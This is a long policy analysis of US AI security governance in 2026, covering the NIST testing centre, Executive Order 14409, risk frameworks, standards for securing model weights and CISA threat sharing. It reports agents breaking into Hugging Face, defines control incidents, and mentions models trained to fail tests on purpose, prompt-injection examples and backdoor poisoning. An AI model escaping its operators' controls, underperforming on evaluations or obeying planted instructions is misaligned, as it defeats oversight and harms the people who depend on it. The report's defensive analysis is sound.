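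After testing, the centre tells the developer what it found. The developer can then fix any flaws, delay the release or do nothing. NIST said the May agreements would encourage "voluntary product improvements", but the centre has no power to require them.

### The few results the public has seen

In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The published reports compared each model with earlier ones on tasks in biology, hacking and software development. Both institutes tested the same models with their own methods, so each could check a surprising result against the other's findings.

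The centre has since published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, cites two of them in a letter to White House officials. The first, from 30 September 2025, described security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, and the second, from 1 May 2026, evaluated a newer model, V4 Pro. Budd credits the centre with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and with helping businesses avoid unsafe products.

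DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre could test them without asking the company. But such a test comes after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. A downloaded model runs without the filters that a company puts around a model on its own servers. If testers send the same dangerous request to a downloaded Chinese model without filters and to an American model with them, the filters account for part of any gap in the results. This is the right comparison for a bank that plans to run the downloaded model itself, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which laboratory trains its models more carefully. The scores can also depend on how many attempts the testers make and which tricks they use to get past a refusal.

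A US agency that publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones also gives foreign readers a reason to discount its work, even if every figure is right.

The centre tests far more than its publications suggest. Two people familiar with its work told the AI policy publication Transformer in mid-2026 that the centre was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The centre shares the results with developers and parts of the government.

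### Two directors in four months

The centre depends on a small number of specialists. Transformer writes that people in the field consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. It names Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, as the centre's head of AI safety. The Associated Press reports that some staff have left. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the people the centre needs can easily earn more at private companies. His solution, quoted in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, is to bring in experts for "tours of duty".

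The centre has had even more trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says some officials attribute his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The administration knew Burns's background when it appointed him, though it is reasonable to object to a director testing the rivals of his former laboratory.

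Burns's successor, Chris Fall, led the centre when it announced the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements were a reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier security reviews as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for public release. The announcement then disappeared from NIST's website, and the Hindustan Times reported that White House officials had ordered its removal. The agreements may still be in force.

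Fall resigned after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this on 21 July, the same day OpenAI said its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026), Raman was to take over. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job alongside his own.

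### Executive Order 14409

Trump called off a first signing of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, then signed a version on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary scheme for showing the government the best ones early. It also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

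Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmark. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

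The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer who offered two days would still be within the scheme. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before any public release. The order also does not specify what access the government gets while deciding whether a model is covered, although measuring a model's hacking skill would be hard without using it.

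The order bars officials from interpreting its scheme as a licensing requirement. It also leaves the centre out. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and the director of NIST is one of several officials they consult. The NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon, but not NIST, on whether a model is covered. Some administration officials complained that the order assigned the centre's existing work to a new group, the Hindustan Times reports.

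The overlap is partial because the benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold. TRAINS was set up to look at both dangers.

The NSA has more expertise in hacking than a civilian office. It breaks into foreign networks, so it knows which steps of an attack are hard and which an AI model could make easy. The transfer may therefore improve hacking tests specifically, as long as the NSA can find people who also understand AI models.

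### The halt to publication

Within about a week of the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. The Hindustan Times reported this, citing people familiar with the matter. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security officials to have more say over evaluations, and some colleagues saw the halt as part of that contest. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of models.

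The halt was first described as temporary. An agency about to classify its benchmark would reasonably want to check that a civilian office was not publishing something similar. But the White House said it had completed the framework by the beginning of August, and in November the centre was still publishing nothing, so waiting for the framework no longer explains the halt. Budd raised the halt with the White House in his letter of 26 June, and Congress was asking about it in August, according to the Associated Press.

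### The restriction of Mythos and Fable

Also in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls normally limit what a company may send abroad, but these led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then had a restricted release for two weeks.

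The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which took the decision, and it seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days earlier. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

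The centre's influence is hard for outsiders to measure, because a technical briefing can shape a decision without being reported in the press. But the administration had every reason to cite any finding that justified taking the models offline, and a report without such a finding would have helped Anthropic. Because publication was halted, Anthropic's customers could not tell how far the centre's findings supported the decision.

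The episode also shows that the word "voluntary" in the June order gives developers little protection. The ban on licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Export control law gave the government a separate way to stop a release, without a published threshold or a deadline. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may decide that it is unwise to decline an invitation. De Mooy thinks the laboratories have reasoned in roughly this way.

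It is unclear whether foreign evaluators lost access during the June shutdown. The British institute had already tested the models by then, since Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, lists vulnerabilities the institute found. The card lists none from the American centre, which may have found nothing or may have told the company privately.

By September the restriction on foreign testers was explicit. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and the British institute did not get it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until the US government had tested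 them. A senior official explained that the White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the request. The British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the loss was not total. If the policy only determines who tests first, it delays British testing. If the US review takes up the weeks before release, British testers will get the model when everyone else does, and people will already be using it when they find a flaw. The joint tests of 2024 avoided this problem by giving both governments the model at the same time.

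### What is known about the classified review

The White House met the order's deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the result, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It has classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework, which sets out how companies take part, is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Developers of open-source models were mostly left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

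Some kind of review is taking place. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The official who spoke to Politico said the policy was for the US to test every new frontier model first. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the centre as having a role in the framework, so the officials the order left out seem to be doing some of the work.

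None of this shows that the NSA has run its classified benchmark on a model. Altman's remark does not specify which agency tested Astra, for how long, or whether the NSA's director declared it a covered frontier model. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers the explanation that there is not much to hide yet. In the commentator's view, the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and the framework mainly gives officials a head start on what is coming. That is plausible for the science of keeping models under control, but less so for hacking, where the NSA has decades of experience.

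### The move towards the White House

The centre's new name reflects the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence. NIST had retitled its general page on AI "Super intelligence" by 30 September, and Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October.

It also came with a change in who directs the centre. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters repeated the report but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made.

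The same report quotes a senior Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns, and about two months before Cairncross helped to halt publication. If the official is right, the October plan revealed an arrangement that already existed.

The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November was quick to set up, but it is hard for Congress or a court to examine because no document specifies who may change a finding.

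It also depends on which White House official receives the centre's findings. Cairncross lost his post that same month. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change, who said that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials to do the job effectively. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Defense Department's chief information officer and may be a better judge of technical findings. But the centre has gone through two directors and one White House supervisor in eight months. Meanwhile, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has taken charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

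### The budget and H.R. 9363

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The centre is spreading the loan over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the centre's and Transformer puts it at almost six, probably because only Transformer includes the loan.

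The flat budget is a cut in practice, because the centre took on three more developers in May and each new generation of models can attempt longer and more complicated tasks, which cost more to test. A loan does not help much with salaries, since few people leave a well-paid job for a post whose funding runs out in two years.

H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and during the committee's debate he offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it. He explained, according to FedScoop, that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources cite a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee,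 currently $20 million. Both explanations may be true. Authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre by reorganising the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill to let the centre do what it does now, a little better. That would help somewhat with recruitment. The bill would not require developers to hand over models or officials to heed the results, and the centre could still be instructed not to publish.

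The bill also orders a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST. Some committee members have considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, which has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. They worry that Commerce's purpose of promoting growth can conflict with finding fault in the products of the most successful companies. A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would keep the centre in Commerce but outside NIST, and have it license private auditors.

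The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The next Congress may approve more money. Democrats will control it, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said she would have supported the $100 million.

### The dispute over secrecy and independence

Some of what the centre and the NSA know should stay secret. Hickok (2026) criticises the June order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but explains the reason for classifying the benchmark. Adversaries who read it could work out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the benchmark would also make the test unreliable, because a developer could train a model on the tasks, or train it to fail them and so stay under the threshold. Publishing some findings would help criminals until someone repairs the affected software.

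These arguments for secrecy apply to the test questions and some of the answers, but not to the existence of a review, its deadlines or the kind of ability that triggers it. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key length at which the rules applied but kept its methods of assessment secret. A company could tell whether it had to comply without learning anything about how the government broke codes. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can read a key length off a product, while hacking skill has to be measured. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or ability, with the detailed tests kept classified.

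Budd supports the administration's security aims, praises the NSA's expertise and wants it to work with the centre. But he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help outside researchers build better tests and that the DeepSeek reports served American interests because people could read them. The request is modest and hard to refuse on security grounds, because officials could still withhold anything dangerous.

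Fairness between companies is another argument for openness. The three developers that saw a draft of the framework could plan their releases around it, while a smaller competitor could not. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework, as has the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit over the framework and the fear that secrecy could conceal corruption. No evidence of corruption has emerged, but officials who can delay a product worth billions under secret rules could favour a friendly company undetected.

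How close the centre should be to the president is a harder question, because the Mythos episode supports both sides. The centre had tested the model and was part of the department that issued the order, yet its work seems to have had little influence. Supporters of the White House arrangement can argue that findings need to reach the people who decide, and that the centre's independence was of little use if those people ignored it. But those people were fighting one another, and under the October plan the centre's leaders would report to one of them, Cairncross, who could then decide which findings the others saw.

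Closeness and independence are compatible if someone outside the chain of command can check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time and cost to a review that is supposed to take no more than 30 days. The assessors could catch an error in a classified test that the public will never see, but they would still depend on the Pentagon for funding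 and would be badly placed to resist a president who wanted a particular answer.

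## NIST's guidance on AI risk and the standards written elsewhere

NIST is better known for its written guidance than for its testing centre. Its main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary, but contracts and state laws can put organisations that ignore such a document at a disadvantage. In 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove several subjects from the framework, and in 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium. Over the same period, NIST expanded its work on protecting AI systems from attack. British, European and international bodies also write AI standards, but the best-known scale for protecting a model's weights comes from RAND.

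### How a voluntary document gains force

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the management of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and look up their accounts. To govern, the bank decides who may approve such systems and who is accountable for them. To map, its staff write down what the agent can access, whom it could harm and who might attack it. To measure, they test it, perhaps by sending it emails with hidden instructions to forward another customer's statement. To manage, they act on the results by fixing the agent, removing some of its access or dropping the project.

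NIST leaves a bank to decide how many hidden instructions its AI agent may obey before the bank must stop using it. Because each organization sets its own tolerance, a hospital and a games studio can use the same framework, but it is also hard for any organization to fail it.

NIST guidance can become binding through government purchasing. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, catalogues protective measures such as limits on who can open a file. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, both require contractors to implement the catalogue. A cloud company that must meet these terms for its federal customers will often find it cheaper to run the same controls for everyone. Private buyers can also copy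 a NIST document into a contract, and a supplier that ignores it can then be sued for breach.

State law can do the same by offering legal protection to companies that follow a framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care when they used AI for decisions about jobs, housing or medical care. A company could have shown this care by running a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). But Colorado repealed the act on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect. The replacement has no explicit duty of care and drops the old defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Goodwin still expects companies to use such frameworks, because the new law stops developers and users of AI from shifting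 liability for discrimination to each other by contract, so each will want proof that it was careful.

Texas has kept its version, which took effect in January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) sets penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure. The defence is awkwardly drafted, but it seems to protect a company that both finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework.

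The Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change the terms of the statute's defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. A company that dislikes the change can rely on another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework instead.

Colorado's law dealt with discrimination and Texas's covers matters such as manipulation and sexual content, so neither is mainly about security. California's SB 53 is more relevant because it requires large developers to explain how they draw on national and international standards. That gives NIST's documents a place in the companies' published safety frameworks.

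### What the administration changed

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that the plan also sought new procurement standards requiring AI sold to the government to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". In August 2026, NIST's website still described the framework's revision as in progress.

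The deletions should do little direct damage to security, because the 2023 text lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and the instruction does not change that. One argument for the change is that a technical agency that takes positions on divisive subjects may lose the trust of buyers who disagree. A narrower document could also survive more changes of government.

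Misinformation is partly a security subject. A hostile state might poison a model so that it slants its answers on political questions. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count this as one way to subvert a model, but the least worrying one, because ordinary evaluations can detect such a slant fairly easily. The administration has not abandoned the subject. One group in NIST's consortium is working with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation produced by language models.

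The greater harm may be to NIST's reputation. A buyer who writes the framework into a long-term contract wants to know that NIST will revise it when the evidence changes, and the instruction suggests that NIST can also revise it after an election.

NIST has also lost staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that Matthew Scholl, who headed NIST's Computer Security Division, and about a dozen of his staff had accepted the government's retirement offers. The division writes much of NIST's security guidance. In a March 2026 overview for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) asked how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

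On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, the NIST AI Consortium. Its new aims include promoting American AI and AI-enabled science, and existing members must sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which brought back some of the earlier safety work.

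It is hard to tell how much work the change of direction interrupted, because NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements since it was set up under Biden, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By October the consortium had been renamed the NIST SI Consortium, because a presidential order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

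### The security work that grew

In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The draft follows the structure of the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use, so they can add AI to their existing procedures without starting a second programme. It sorts its advice under three headings. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "defend" covers using AI to detect and respond to attacks, and "thwart" covers attacks that others carry out with AI.

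The control overlays are more specific. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system. The catalogue already contains a control called least privilege, which gives each user only the access that a task needs. Under this control, the bank's email agent would be able to read the account of the customer who wrote in, but not read other accounts or move money. NIST published an outline of the overlays in January 2026. Federal contractors already have to follow the catalogue, so officials could turn a finished overlay into a contract term more easily than they could a new framework.

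The testing centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards for agents, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because the operator of a website that receives an order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what that person allowed it to do. By late March, NIST had received about 400 submissions on agent security. It was also planning guidelines against distillation.

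The July break-in at Hugging Face made some of this work urgent. In October the testing centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an event is not a control incident in this sense if an attacker's hidden text directs the agent. The agencies also define a near miss, in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

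The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. These practices cover such a warning, but a company can ignore them without legal penalty.

In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December. It also published the findings of a workshop on AI incidents attended by more than 400 people. It now plans to revise its general guide to incident response, perhaps with a separate part on harm from misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One reason is that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than people can respond.

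This is more AI security guidance than NIST was producing in 2023, but much of it is still drafts and outlines, and buyers will rarely write a draft into a contract.

### From a British code to a European standard

The most developed foreign standard on AI security began in Britain. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA published guidelines for building secure AI systems, with the support of agencies from more than a dozen other countries. In May 2024, the British government asked for views on a draft code of practice and said it wanted to turn it into a global standard. It published the final code in January 2025. The code's thirteen principles cover a system from design to disposal.

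The government then took its voluntary code to ETSI, a standards body based in France whose members include companies from around the world. Britain had kept its place in ETSI after leaving the European Union. In spring 2025 ETSI issued the code's requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which its own members could approve. To become a European Standard, the text also had to go through a public enquiry and a vote by national standards organisations. It passed, and ETSI announced EN 304 223 in January 2026, so the British code became a European Standard in about a year. National standards bodies across much of Europe must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

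One requirement is that developers who share parts of a model also publish cryptographic hashes of those parts. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. A hospital that downloads a model can compute the hash itself and compare it with the published one. If they differ, someone has altered the file or the download has failed.

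Checking a model against the hash its developer published takes little effort, and an auditor can verify that it was done, which is not true of most of the NIST framework. The check doesn't detect poisoned training data, because the developer would publish a correct hash of the corrupted model.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the late European standards and China

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, applies to an organisation rather than a product. Under the standard, a company sets a policy on AI, assigns responsibility, assesses its risks, chooses controls and checks whether they work. Much of this resembles the NIST framework. The main difference is that a company can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard and issue a certificate, whereas NIST does not certify anyone against its framework.

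Certification gives a buyer some outside evidence, but the company chooses and pays the certifier, and the audit covers the management system. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but this does not establish whether a foreign intelligence service could steal Claude's weights. The Financial Times report on security at the leading laboratories suggests that a capable service could.

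In the European Union, some standards have a stronger legal effect. A company that follows a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act enjoys a presumption that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European standards outside telecommunications, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only that October. EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay the act's implementation, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow. EN 304 223 does not fill the gap, because the Commission did not request it under the act and it carries no such presumption. (The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models is a separate arrangement.)

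China takes part in the international work as a full member. The committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, though the American standards institute ANSI runs its secretariat. Each participating country has one vote on a draft, so a larger delegation gets no extra votes. A large delegation can still gain influence before the vote by supplying the first text and sending people to every drafting meeting. The AI Action Plan objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

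NIST's answer is the "zero draft", a thorough first text that it prepares with American companies and researchers and then submits to a standards body. The current drafts cover testing AI systems and documenting models and data. One of NIST's aims in the March overview was for the US to "dominate" AI technical standards. That aim may not persuade other countries to adopt an American text, but a good first draft is useful regardless of who wrote it. Preparing these drafts also takes experienced staff, so the retirements of 2025 could do the most harm here.

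### Levels of protection for model weights

None of these documents settles how well a company should guard a model's weights. EN 304 223 requires appropriate controls on access to models and data but doesn't specify which attackers the controls must withstand. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

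| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

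Level 5 requires extreme isolation. One measure is a strict limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An intruder who can send out ten megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to steal all of it. At ten kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than three years. The limit is hard to maintain if the same machines have to serve millions of customers, and it does not stop an insider from carrying out a disk.

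The SL5 Task Force has been working since 2025 on how a laboratory could reach this level. Some of the necessary hardware also appears in the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, who asked more than 20 experts and industry leaders to rank priorities in AI security. Confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing them, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights ranked eighth.

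RAND cannot require a laboratory to reach any level, and nobody issues an official rating. If NIST published such a scale, a defence contract could require level 4 and an auditor could check compliance. Gekker and colleagues want technical standards that provide measurable security baselines. Banerjee and Aarne call for voluntary NIST frameworks with concrete guidance on protecting AI systems throughout their development. They also point out that RAND's report covers keeping weights secret, and that no equivalent exists for protecting them from tampering. That gap matters because poisoning can take very little material. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

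In its March overview, NIST planned a baseline standard for data centres with optional additions for higher security. This would amount to a simple scale of security levels, the closest NIST has come to one. The draft that followed, SP 800-239, analyses the threats to AI data centres and recommends basic measures. It divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, though Mondaq finds that most of the discussion concerns operators.

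NIST has good reason not to copy RAND's scale unchanged. The scale measures attackers by people, time and money, but AI agents are changing how much a given number of people can do, as the speed of the Hugging Face break-in showed. If ten criminals with such agents can mount an operation that used to need a hundred specialists, a laboratory built to level 3 could lose its weights to the kind of group it was built to stop. An official scale would need regular revision by people who see real attacks. NIST, working with the NSA, could do this better than RAND, but only if it keeps the staff needed for the work.

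### Weight with US buyers and courts

On paper, American law is fairly open to standards from elsewhere. A 1995 statute requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. Texas accepts any recognised framework, and a programme based on ISO/IEC 42001 would have satisfied Colorado's repealed requirement, according to LawFuel. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if they follow one of several security frameworks, which include international standards as well as NIST's.

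NIST has an advantage with buyers because federal contracts already refer to its documents. A company that sells to the Pentagon must follow NIST controls, and it will resist paying for a second set. A company that sells mainly in Europe has the opposite incentive. NIST's documents are also free, while ISO charges for its standards.

Courts have more freedom. In an ordinary negligence case, a published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done, and an expert witness can rely on a European one. A plaintiff could argue that EN 304 223 called for hashes, that the developer published none and that a hospital installed a corrupted model as a result. The developer could reply that no American agency required them, which would help but would not be a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm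 because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs then had none.

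## CISA and the sharing of threat information between companies and government

A company under attack needs to know whether anyone else has seen the same attack, so it has to ask an organisation that hears from many victims. In the United States that has mainly been CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Since January 2025 the department has closed two forums in which companies advised or met officials, CISA has lost more than a quarter of its staff, and the law that protects companies when they share threat information has lapsed twice. Anthropic and the Treasury have since set up their own programmes, but both deal mainly with flaws in software, whereas CISA's process can start with a report of an attack.

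### From a company's report to a warning

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 so that its analysts could work on threats with analysts from large technology and security companies. In 2024 the collaborative ran two exercises in which officials and companies, including AI developers, practiced responding to attacks on AI systems. On 14 January 2025 CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide to what a company should report about an attack on an AI system and what CISA will do with the report.

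Suppose a firm that sells scheduling software to hospitals uses an AI agent to write code. The agent reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it sends the firm's passwords to an unknown server. An engineer notices the server's address in the logs. The firm writes a report that records which model it was using, what the hidden text said and where the passwords went. It removes personal details unrelated to the attack, as the 2015 information-sharing act requires, and marks the report with a Traffic Light Protocol label, which tells recipients how widely they may share it. The labels range from red, which restricts a report to the people who receive it, to clear, which lets anyone publish it.

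The firm then sends the report to CISA. The act shields the firm from lawsuits and antitrust claims for sharing the report, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. The act does not protect the firm from lawsuits over the breach itself, so a hospital that lost patient records can still sue the firm for careless security.

CISA's analysts compare the report with others. A single report might describe a quirk of one agent, but four reports that name the same server suggest a campaign. The analysts can ask the NSA or the FBI whether intelligence connects the server to a known group, and ask the model's developer whether it can reproduce the attack. They can first warn the partners best placed to act, such as the developer and the cloud companies that can block the server. They can then publish a warning that omits the victim's name. If readers find the server's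 address in their own logs and report it, CISA can see how far the attack has spread.

Companies could do much of this among themselves, but the number of agreements grows quickly. If every company signs a sharing agreement with every other, ten companies need 45 agreements and a hundred need 4,950. If each signs with a central convenor instead, a hundred companies need only 100. The convenor can also make enquiries when a victim doesn't know which company to ask. After the Hugging Face break-in, a convenor in touch with every large developer could have sent them all the same extract from Hugging Face's logs and asked each to check. The answer might still have been slow, because OpenAI would have had to recognise its own agents.

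### The reductions since January 2025

The first loss was the AI Safety and Security Board. The homeland security department had set it up in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. The direct damage to incident response was probably small, because the board gave advice and did not handle attacks. The same memo removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone companies. This was a greater loss, because that board examined major breaches and published lessons for others.

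On 7 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that give the government collective advice to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes. CIPAC was exempt, so for nearly twenty years banks, power companies and officials used it to discuss weaknesses they did not want attackers to read about. A company can still call CISA, and officials can still brief groups of companies, but when several companies agree on a recommendation to the government, their lawyers have to ask whether the meeting should have been public. Department officials said in early 2026 that they were preparing a successor.

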